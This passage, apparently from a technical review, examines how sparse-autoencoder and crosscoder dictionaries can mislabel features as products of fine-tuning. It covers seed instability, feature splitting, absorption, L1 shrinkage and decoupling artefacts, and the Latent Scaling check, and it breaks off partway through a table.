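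A jointly trained dictionary also still depends on the seed. The new colour in the previous section counted as one latent or three, depending on the dictionary, and two seeds might likewise give different counts for the same change. No published study seems to have retrained a crosscoder on the same two models from several seeds and reported how much the number of fine-tuned-only latents varies, so the uncertainty in these counts is unknown.

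### Do the unstable latents matter?

Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence that unstable latents, the ones that fail to reappear, are unimportant enough to ignore. They set the activations of randomly chosen latents to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers compensated by removing four times as many unstable latents. Even so, removing unstable latents barely reduced the share of variance that the SAE explained, while removing stable ones reduced it substantially. When the researchers replaced GPT-2's activations with the reduced reconstructions, removing unstable latents also damaged next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones.

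Stable and unstable latents also respond to different kinds of text. An automated pipeline used a language model to describe what the texts that activate each latent have in common. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. A typical unstable latent responds to words beginning with "Tro", and a typical stable one to the phrase "no longer". GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable from the descriptions alone in 88 of 100 cases.

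However, the masking experiment compares only the most and least stable latents. By one of the paper's counts, about 10% of latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries were unstable and 52% were stable (another count gives 8% and 45%), which leaves more than a third in between. If a quarter of latents go unmatched in an average comparison, the unstable ones can account for at most 10 percentage points and the stable ones for fewer than 3. So about half of the unmatched latents must come from the middle group, whose importance the experiment did not test.

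A feature that fine-tuning added might also resemble an unstable latent. Kassem and colleagues point out that the changes from narrow fine-tuning are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction loss, even when they have a large effect on behaviour. Rare latents are the least reproducible. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, matched the latents of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds. Latents active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their matches, while the most frequent had 0.96. A researcher who discards rare, weakly contributing latents to reduce noise may also discard the new features.

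A second reply is that the unstable latents are different descriptions of the same thing, because of the ambiguity of basis described in the previous section. Gerasimov and colleagues first support this with the effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of directions occupies, weighting each dimension by its use. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream, the unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents.

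The researchers then fitted a subspace to the unstable latents of one SAE and found that it captured nearly as much of another SAE's unstable latents as a subspace fitted to those latents did. Much of this overlap is expected by chance when the subspace is large, since a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of the squared length of directions in a 768-dimensional space. But a simple classifier trained to identify one SAE's unstable latents by their decoder directions worked almost as well on other SAEs, so the unstable latents of different runs do tend to lie in the same region.

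An artificial example shows that such a region is enough to cause instability. Gerasimov and colleagues built 32-dimensional activations, each the sum of eight features from a set of 100. Eighty of the features had directions spread over the whole space, and the other twenty lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the eighty in nearly every run, but the latents for the twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

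If many do, comparing subspaces would remove part of the false novelty, but it would miss any feature that fine-tuning added inside a subspace the base model already used. In the example, adding a twenty-first feature in the plane would leave the plane unchanged.

### Plausible descriptions from untrained networks

Reading the texts that activate an unmatched latent does not show whether it is an artefact. One unmatched latent in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its nearest available partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to short runs of characters inside longer words.

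In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described a sample of latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones where the latent was active. For the largest model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and randomised versions. When the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of each token's usual vector, the scores fell nearly to chance.

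A random network has learned nothing, but the same word in its input still produces similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word that makes sense to a person. Heap and colleagues found that latents from the randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The scores did not reflect this difference, though they separated trained and random networks better in the smaller models.

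In model diffing, a clear description of a latent found only in the fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning created it. A better check is whether the latent reappears when the dictionary is retrained with different seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2, hardly any latents were stable, although many again received high scores for their descriptions. Even a latent that recurs in every dictionary of the fine-tuned model may not be new, because it can correspond to something the base model already represented.

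### Making dictionaries more consistent

A lower baseline would make real changes easier to see, and the choice of sparsity rule greatly affects the baseline. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs, and they cite earlier work in which smaller L1 dictionaries shared more than 90% of their latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several rules on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in each dictionary. JumpReLU gives each latent its own activation threshold, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of *k*.

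| Sparsity rule | Average number of active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 2.8% | 72% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 9.8% | 52% |

The L1 penalty nearly eliminates unstable latents but leaves 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK. It may also produce this consistency by pushing every run towards the same composed latents, such as the "blue square" in the previous section.

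Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with TopK among the most consistent. They measured consistency by the average cosine between matched latents and tuned each type of SAE to maximise it. TopK reached about 0.80 on Pythia-160M, while the L1 SAEs had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average. The disagreement shows how much the result depends on tuning and on the measure. Even with this tuning, about 17% of the matched TopK latents had a cosine below 0.58, so the no-change baseline at a threshold of 0.7 would be at least that high.

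A more direct approach is to restrict where the decoder directions can point. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or in practice of cluster centres computed from them. A relaxed version allows small departures. On DINOv2, the average cosine between matched directions from different runs was 0.93 for the relaxed version and 0.54 for a TopK SAE, with almost the same reconstruction quality.

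These results come from vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction. The consistency may also come partly from initialization. Fel and colleagues published a code sketch in which the directions start at the cluster centres instead of at random, so runs with the same centres start with the same dictionary. Li reports that Brzozowski and Chung have since traced the stability of archetypal SAEs to their initialization and to how stability was scored.

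Two SAE training runs can learn similar latents because they started from the same initial weights. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, because its makers told them that all the SAEs were trained with the same seed. Starting the fine-tuned model's SAE from the base model's SAE raises the same concern. This would probably reduce the number of unmatched latents, but it could also carry over the base dictionary's way of splitting the activations and hide a real change.

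Dictionaries can differ from each other even when each one closely matches the true features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data made from 80 features. On average, the latent that best matched a true feature had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it, but matched latents from different runs had a similarity of only 0.77 with each other, because the spare latents gave each run several good ways to represent the same feature.

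Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs instead of constraining a single run. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. During the brief training, some latents drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. The method has a drawback for model diffing, because a feature that fine-tuning added may be too rare to be among the latents it keeps.

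## Does a larger dictionary find new features or re-describe old ones?

Two dictionaries of the same network can also differ because one is larger. Researchers choose the number of latents before training and cannot determine the right number from the network. The choice matters because many latents in a small dictionary are absent from a larger one, which has several narrower latents in place of each. The larger dictionary is therefore not just the smaller one with missed features added.

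Bricken and colleagues called this "feature splitting" in 2023. They trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer transformer and looked at latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents had one base64 latent. The dictionary with 4,096 had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that decode to readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

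One conjecture is that the network has an ideal set of features, often in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one latent. If so, larger dictionaries approximate that set better, and the number of features that fine-tuning added should level off as the dictionary grows. Alternatively, many of the narrow latents may be combinations of features, such as "blue square", in which case larger dictionaries move away from the network's own units.

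The narrow latents differ in their effects on the network's output. A broad latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine-learning texts raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". This fits both accounts, since a combination also has different effects from its parts. Bricken and colleagues also noticed that latents sometimes merged as well as split when the dictionary grew, which is harder to reconcile with a simple tree of ever finer features.

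### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed a more direct test called SAE stitching. The test adds the contribution of one latent from a larger SAE, with its original activation values, to the reconstruction of a smaller SAE trained on the same activations. If the average squared error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE missed, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE had already reconstructed that part of the activation, so the stitched version counts it twice, and they call the latent a reconstruction latent.

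A line of algebra shows where the boundary lies. Let **r** be what the smaller SAE leaves unexplained on some token, and **v** the vector that the added latent contributes. The change in squared error is

$$\lVert \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{v} \rVert^2 - \lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

If the smaller SAE missed **v** entirely and the rest of **r** is orthogonal to **v**, then **r**·**v** equals ‖**v**‖² and the error falls by ‖**v**‖². If it rebuilt **v** perfectly, **r**·**v** is zero and the error rises by the same amount. The error is unchanged when the smaller SAE rebuilt half of **v**, so a latent can count as "novel" even if the smaller SAE partly captured it, as long as it missed more than half.

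Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues compare each latent of the larger SAE with the closest decoder direction in the smaller one. For GPT-2, they treat the latent as novel if the cosine similarity is below 0.7. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the effect on the error changed sign at a lower cosine similarity, so they set the threshold at 0.4.

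The thresholds may differ because of how many directions the smaller SAE uses to approximate **v**. If it uses only the closest direction, with cosine *c*, it can rebuild at most a share *c*² of the squared length, which reaches one half at *c* ≈ 0.71. If it uses three perpendicular directions, each with cosine *c*, the share is 3*c*², which reaches one half at *c* ≈ 0.41. The lower threshold would therefore make sense if the smaller Gemma dictionary typically covers a latent with several of its own, but Leask and colleagues chose both thresholds by inspecting the data and did not test this explanation. Whatever the reason, a latent with a cosine of 0.5 counts as novel in one network and as a re-description in the other, so researchers cannot compare counts of unmatched latents across networks just by using the same threshold.

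The shortcut is also imperfect within one network. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, compares the shortcut with the direct test for GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents.

| Closest cosine in the smaller SAE | Adding the latent lowers the error | Adding the latent raises the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 628 | 29 | 657 |
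| above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 | 879 |

The two methods agree on about 80% of the latents. The shortcut classifies 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) as novel, while the direct test classifies 909 (59%) as novel. Most of the disagreement comes from latents that have a close match in the smaller dictionary but still improve its reconstruction. Bussmann and Leask described the choice of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary.

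Different random starts cannot explain most of the 43%. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7, so about 6% of the latents in these SAEs go unmatched even when the dictionary size stays the same. They trained these SAEs with an L1 penalty, which also gave the most reproducible latents in the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues.

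The larger dictionary both finds new features and re-describes old ones. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the difference in error between the two SAEs. Leask and colleagues then replaced groups of the remaining latents with their counterparts from the larger SAE. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, although individual swaps often raised the error. By repeating the two steps, they moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288.

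The error kept falling as the dictionaries grew, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, and the last doubling still reduced it by 6%. Bussmann and Leask built a dictionary of about 40,000 latents by collecting only the novel latents from successively larger SAEs and retraining the decoder. It had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304 latents, which suggests that many of the ordinary SAE's latents describe the same content more sparsely. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the collected dictionary has far more latents active at once.

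### Absent from the dictionary, present in the network

One of the 657 novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the 768-latent dictionary respond to words like "suggest" and "note", to "surely" and "no doubt", and to "protect" and "security", but their cosine similarity with it is 0.35 or less. Leask and colleagues compared the errors of the two SAEs on tokens where the "make sure" latent is active and on tokens where it is inactive.

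| Dictionary | Error when "make sure" is inactive | Error when it is active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

Both SAEs do worse on these tokens, but the smaller one's error rises twice as much. The average over all 657 latents shows a similar pattern. The smaller SAE evidently leaves out something in the activations at "make sure".

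Both dictionaries describe the same GPT-2, so the network contained this information even though the first dictionary had no latent for it. If a researcher had trained the first dictionary on a base model and the second on its fine-tuned version, the "make sure" latent and hundreds of others would have looked like products of fine-tuning.

Using dictionaries of the same size for both models does not remove the problem. A small dictionary has room only for the features that most reduce its loss. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to give safety instructions, and a researcher trains each model's dictionary on text that model wrote. "Make sure" would be more common in the fine-tuned model's text and might get its own latent for the first time in that model's dictionary. The new latent would reflect a change in how often the phrase occurs, even if the model represents it as before. A crosscoder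 is trained on both models' activations on the same text, which removes this cause, but its capacity is still limited.

Stitching could expose some of these cases. A researcher could add the apparently new latent to the base model's SAE and measure the reconstruction error on the base model's activations. If the error fell, the base model already had the content and its dictionary had missed it. A rise would be harder to interpret, because the base SAE might already reconstruct the content or the base model might lack it.

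### What is an Einstein latent made of?

Some reconstruction latents had high cosine similarity with several latents of the smaller SAE at once, which suggested that they were combinations. To look for the parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE rebuilds each decoder direction from a smaller set of directions, called meta-latents. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 decoder directions, it had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four to rebuild each direction.

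The large dictionary has a latent for Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE splits that latent's direction into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It also splits the "Rugby" latent into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words beginning with R, among others.

The researchers tested whether such decompositions make sense in general by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asking which of five latent descriptions they matched best. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by guessing. The four wrong answers were random latents, however, so the model only had to tell Einstein from subjects as remote as rugby, which is easier than telling him from other German physicists.

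The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from smaller SAEs and retrained its encoder, the meta-SAE reconstructed the large dictionary only slightly less well. So many of the large dictionary's latents seem to be partly mixtures of latents that a small dictionary already contains.

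The decomposition is only partial, because the meta-SAE explains just 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. For a typical direction of length 1, that corresponds to a cosine of about 0.74 between the direction and its reconstruction, and leaves a missing part of length 0.67. Some of the missing part may be shared properties excluded by the limit of about four meta-latents, some may be training noise, and some may be specific to Einstein. GPT-2 would need something specific to him to distinguish him from other famous German physicists, since most of the same parts describe them equally well. A good approximate decomposition also does not prove that the network represents Einstein by combining these parts. Any large collection of related directions will have common components, and the parts a meta-SAE finds depend on its own size and sparsity rule.

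A fine-tuned-only latent might have the same make-up, a little over half old and the rest new, and the stitching test and the shortcut could disagree about it. If four perpendicular directions in the base dictionary contribute equally to 55% of the latent's squared length, its cosine with each is only 0.37. The shortcut would count it as novel at both thresholds Leask and colleagues used, even the lenient one for Gemma. But adding it to a base SAE that already reconstructed the 55% would make the reconstruction worse, so the stitching test would classify the latent as a re-description.

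Splitting also makes the share of fine-tuned-only latents hard to interpret. Suppose a crosscoder has 10,000 latents, 50 of them (0.5%) fine-tuned-only, and a researcher trains another with 100,000. If old and new features split at the same rate, the larger crosscoder has 500 fine-tuned-only latents and the share stays at 0.5%. If only the old features split, the count stays at 50 and the share drops to 0.05%. If the smaller dictionary lacked latents for most of the new features because they were rare, the share could rise. Lindsey and colleagues reported a share of just under 0.5% for a dictionary of one million latents, and that share would be the same at other sizes only if old and new features split at the same rate.

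### Latents with holes in them

After feature splitting, latents still match their descriptions. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a less visible problem called feature absorption, in which a latent seems to track a general feature but fails to activate on some instances of it because narrower latents activate instead.

In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, a latent responds to words that start with S, but not to the word "short". To check whether the network still represented the first letter of "short", Chanin and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to recognise words that start with S. The probe worked on "short", and the network could spell the word. Another latent, which responds to forms of "short", supplied the missing information. Its cosine similarity with the probe was only about a fifth of the main latent's,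 but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's "starts with S" direction.

The researchers then set the "short" latent to zero, which damaged the network's ability to name the first letter more than zeroing any other latent did. Zeroing it no longer had a significant effect if they first removed its component along the probe's direction. The network was therefore using the first-letter feature on this token even though the latent named after that feature was inactive.

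The sparsity penalty encourages absorption whenever one feature implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE can fold the "starts with S" direction into the "short" latent and switch the general latent off for that word. The reconstruction stays exact, with one latent active instead of two. Absorption needs no extra latents, unlike learning a latent for every combination of colour and shape, so limiting the dictionary's size does not prevent it.

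Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on artificial data with four features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent did not activate whenever the specific feature was present. On real networks, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, since it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over. The Einstein latent's "capital E" component may well come from absorption too.

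In model diffing, absorption can make one difference between dictionaries look like two changes in the network. Suppose the base model's dictionary has a general latent for refusals, and the fine-tuned model's dictionary has that latent plus a narrower one for refusing to discuss weapons. If the narrower latent absorbs the weapons refusals, a researcher will find one latent that looks new and another that seems to have stopped responding to those refusals. Both could appear because the second dictionary has a separate latent for weapons refusals, even if the network represents refusal the same way as before.

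### Nested dictionaries

If the trouble is that specific latents take over the work of general ones, one remedy is to make the general latents work without them. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a dictionary made of nested groups, like Russian dolls. The first group of latents must rebuild the activations alone, then the first and second groups together, and so on up to the full dictionary. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss adds up the errors at every size *m* in a chosen list *M*:

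$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents only.

To see why this discourages absorption, let "starts with S" and "short" be perpendicular directions of length 1, so that the activation for "short" is their sum. Suppose the general latent, for "starts with S", is in the first group and the specific latent, for "short", is in a later one. The first group's squared error on "short" is 2 if the general latent is inactive, because the group then reconstructs nothing, and 1 if it is active. The full dictionary can reconstruct the activation exactly in either case, but keeping the general latent active reduces the first group's error. The later latent then has to add only what is specific to "short".

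Bussmann and colleagues trained such SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents in five nested sizes, the smallest with 2,048. They compared them with BatchTopK SAEs, which resemble TopK SAEs but let the number of active latents vary between tokens. With an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05 for the nested version and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The nested version needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. It explained slightly less variance (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

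This is good evidence that much splitting and absorption comes from the training objective, since changing the objective removed most of it while the network stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that nested dictionaries find the network's own features, because first letters form a hierarchy that researchers know in advance, and few properties that fine-tuning might add are so well defined. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a later attempt to refine the method, cites benchmark results in which nesting substantially reduced absorption, splitting and composition. It still aims to remove redundant latents and make the meanings of the rest more stable.

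A nested dictionary would let a researcher count new latents level by level and distinguish a broad new feature from a refinement of an old one. But the researcher also chooses the size of each level, which determines whether the first level has room only for separate colours and shapes or for every combination of them.

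## How many of the latents labelled fine-tuned-only survive a check?

Researchers who use a crosscoder don't have to match two dictionaries, but they can still mislabel latents. A latent labelled fine-tuned-only may have a short base decoder because the base model lacks the concept, but the training loss can also shorten the decoder when the base model has the concept.

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with the usual L1 penalty on middle-layer activations from the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web text and conversations. Of its more than 72,000 latents, 3,176 (about 4%) counted as fine-tuned-only. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that most of these looked more like noise than meaningful concepts. The researchers traced this to two effects of the L1 penalty, which they named Complete Shrinkage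 and Latent Decoupling.

### Complete Shrinkage

The L1 penalty increases with the length of each decoder direction, so training makes every direction somewhat shorter than accurate reconstruction requires and can shrink an already short one to zero.

Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with strength *a* in the base model, and the crosscoder has a latent that is active with value 1 whenever the concept is present. If the base decoder has length *b*, the part of the loss that depends on it is

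$$(a - b)^2 + \lambda b$$

The minimum is at *b* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero if *a* is less than λ/2. The same subtraction applies to the fine-tuned decoder. With λ = 0.4, each decoder's length shrinks by 0.2, which is a much larger proportion of a short decoder than of a long one.

| Strength in the fine-tuned model | Strength in the base model | Decoder lengths (fine-tuned, base) | Relative norm difference | The same score without the penalty |
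|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05, 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the penalty lifts a latent over the 0.9 threshold even though the base model has the concept at 30% of the fine-tuned model's strength. The error is worse in the second row, where the two strengths are nearly equal. The latent would count as shared without the penalty, but with it gets the highest possible score. Weakly represented concepts are therefore especially vulnerable to this error, because a slight difference between the models is enough for the penalty to remove one decoder and leave the other.

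The concept is still in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder stops reconstructing it there. It therefore ends up in the base model's reconstruction error, where a researcher can look for it.

### Latent Decoupling

Even when the crosscoder reconstructs a concept well in both models, it may use a different latent for each. If both models represent a concept with strength 1 along the same direction, one shared latent with two decoders of length 1 can reconstruct it. So can a pair of latents that are active together, one contributing only to the base model's reconstruction and the other only to the fine-tuned model's.

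| Dictionary | L1 penalty, in units of λ | Active latents (L0) |
|---|---|---|
| one shared latent | 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 | 1 |
| two one-model latents | 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2 | 2 |

The shared latent and the pair give identical reconstructions and identical penalties, so the L1 loss does not favour either. If training happens to produce the pair, a researcher will count one concept as lost and another as gained, although fine-tuning changed nothing.

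The loss can even be lower with the pair if the two models use the concept on overlapping but different sets of tokens. Suppose both models represent it on one group of tokens, only the fine-tuned model does on a second, and only the base model does on a third. An accurate description needs three latents: a shared one for the first group and a one-model latent for each of the others. But two one-model latents can reconstruct everything with the same L1 penalty if both are active on the first group. That frees one latent for something else, which helps because the dictionary's size is limited. The latent that writes to the fine-tuned model is then active both on tokens where only that model represents the concept and on tokens where both models do.

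Minder and colleagues found cases of this in practice, including 109 pairs in which a fine-tuned-only latent and a base-only latent had almost the same direction. Decoupling creates both kinds of latent together, which may help explain why Lindsey and colleagues found nearly as many base-only latents as fine-tuned-only ones in Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Limiting the number of active latents instead

Both problems arise because the L1 penalty measures how strongly latents are active and how long their decoders are. Minder and colleagues replaced it with the BatchTopK rule, which limits the number of active latents directly. For every token and every latent, the crosscoder computes the score

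$$v_i = f_i \left( \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert \right)$$

BatchTopK keeps the *n* × *k* highest latent scores in a batch of *n* tokens and sets all other latent activations to zero. With *k* = 100, the value used in the experiment, it keeps 100,000 activations across a batch of 1,000 tokens, so a complicated token can have more than 100 active latents. After training, latents are selected by a fixed score threshold instead of by comparison within the batch, which keeps the average near 100 per token.

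The loss now consists of the two reconstruction errors and an auxiliary term that reactivates unused latents. It no longer penalizes decoder length, so the best base decoder in the shrinkage example has length *a* instead of *a* − λ/2. The latent in the second row of that table gets its correct score of 0.60 and counts as shared.

The rule also breaks the tie in the decoupling example. A shared latent uses one of the available places on a token, while a pair of one-model latents uses two. Training favours the shared latent because this frees the second place for a latent that reconstructs something else. When the models use the concept on different tokens, the three-latent description needs fewer places than the two-latent one, but it is possible only if the dictionary has room for a third latent. Dumas and colleagues expect that other rules that directly control the number of active latents,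 such as TopK and JumpReLU, would probably work as well.

### Latent Scaling

Changing the sparsity rule should reduce the number of false labels, but researchers need a separate test to check. Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, which measures how much of a latent's fine-tuned decoder direction is present in each model's activations, regardless of the base decoder's length.

Let **d** be the latent's fine-tuned decoder direction, $f_i$ its activation on token *i*, and $\mathbf{y}_i$ an activation vector from one of the models. The researcher looks for the single number β that makes the latent's contribution fit the activations best:

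$$\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_i \mathbf{d} - \mathbf{y}_i \rVert^2$$

Expanding the square gives

$$\beta^2 \lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert^2 \sum_i f_i^2 \;-\; 2\beta \sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{y}_i) \;+\; \sum_i \lVert \mathbf{y}_i \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the answer directly:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{y}_i)}{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert^2 \sum_i f_i^2}$$

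The researcher computes this scale for both models and divides the base model's value by the fine-tuned model's value. A ratio near 0 means the direction is absent from the base model on the tokens where the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means the direction is equally strong in both models on those tokens.

Suppose a latent is active with value 1 on 100 tokens, and its direction has length 1. In the chat model, the activations extend 2 units along that direction on all 100 tokens. In the base model, they do so on only 40 and do not extend along it at all on the other 60. The scales are

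$$\beta^{\text{chat}} = \frac{100 \times 2}{100} = 2.0, \qquad \beta^{\text{base}} = \frac{40 \times 2}{100} = 0.8$$

and the ratio is 0.4. Whether this latent is specific to the chat model depends on the cut-off. Dumas and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.3 in some comparisons and 0.6 in others, so the same latent would fail the first and pass the second.

The ratio can also be the same whether the base model represents the concept at full strength on fewer tokens or more weakly on all of them. For example, it would also be 0.4 if the base model had the concept on all 100 tokens at a strength of 0.8. A researcher would want to tell these cases apart, since the first suggests that fine-tuning made an old direction active in new contexts.

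Latent Scaling can also miss a shared concept, because it measures the base model's activations only along the fine-tuned decoder direction. If the base model represents the concept along a perpendicular direction, the base scale is zero and the latent passes the check. A crosscoder should normally represent such a concept with one shared latent that has a different decoder direction for each model, but the L1 loss is equally low if the crosscoder splits that latent into a decoupled pair.

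### One check for each artefact

To find out which artefact is responsible for a latent's high ratio, Minder and colleagues apply Latent Scaling separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of each activation vector and to the remainder.

The error ratio uses what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. This ratio is high if the base model has the concept but the crosscoder does not reconstruct it there, which indicates Complete Shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstruction. This ratio is high if other latents already reconstruct the concept for the base model, which indicates Latent Decoupling. A fine-tuned-only latent counts as fine-tuned-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

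In the example with 100 tokens, suppose that the latent's base decoder has length zero and that the latent alone reconstructs the concept in the chat model, so both chat scales are 2.0. If no other latent reconstructs the concept for the base model, the whole base scale of 0.8 is in the error, so the error ratio is 0.4 and the latent fails. If a base-only latent reconstructs the concept perfectly, the 0.8 is in the reconstruction instead. The reconstruction ratio is then 0.4 and the latent passes, even though the base model has exactly as much of the concept as in the first case.

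Directions in a large dictionary overlap, which is some reason to be more lenient with the reconstruction ratio. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the fine-tuned model and is absent from the base model, while a shared latent, also with strength 2, is active on the same tokens in both models. If their directions have a cosine of 0.3, the shared latent adds 0.6 to both reconstruction scales. The ratio is then 0.6/2.6, or about 0.23, so a cut-off of 0.2 would reject the concept's latent even though it is fine-tuned-only.

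Minder and colleagues tested the method by measuring how much the scaled latent reduced the squared error in each model. For the L1 crosscoder, a larger share of that reduction occurred in the base model when the latent had a higher ratio, as expected if the ratios measure what the latent contributes.

### The counts for Gemma 2 2B

The two crosscoders sorted the same pair of models very differently.

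| Label | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| fine-tuned-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

The number of fine-tuned-only latents fell by 96%, to about 0.2% of the dictionary. The base-only group almost disappeared, which removed the apparent evidence that fine-tuning made the model forget concepts on a large scale.

Of the 3,176 latents from the L1 crosscoder, 67.1% failed the check, which leaves about 1,045. Only one of the 134 from BatchTopK failed. The L1 failure rate may be even higher, because Minder and colleagues also list the ranks of individual latents, and one with an error ratio of 0.197 has the 404th lowest ratio in the L1 group. At a cut-off of 0.2, no more than about 13% of the group can pass. The two L1 results presumably use different cut-offs, but by either one most of the L1 labels are wrong.

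L1's count of about 1,000 fine-tuned-specific latents and BatchTopK's count of 133 are not directly comparable, because decoder lengths behave differently under the two rules and so the groups differ in size. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm differences and applied the same cut-off to both ratios. At every cut-off they tried, more BatchTopK latents than L1 latents passed. The BatchTopK dictionary should therefore contain more fine-tuned-specific latents than the L1 dictionary, but many of them score below 0.9, so a count of fine-tuned-only latents leaves them out.

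The relative norm difference was more informative in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where it correlated strongly with both the reconstruction ratio (0.73) and the error ratio (0.87). In the L1 crosscoder, the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios were scattered through the ranking by relative norm difference, so raising the threshold would not have isolated them. An activation-patching experiment, which measured how much of the chat model's behaviour each group of latents could reproduce, supported the same conclusion.

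### Moving the cut-offs

No theory determines the thresholds of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so it matters how much the counts change when the thresholds change. The ranks of individual latents are enough to calculate this for a few threshold values. The last two rows of the table count only latents that already have the fine-tuned-only label.

| Condition | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
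| relative norm difference of at least 0.90 | 3,176 | 134 |
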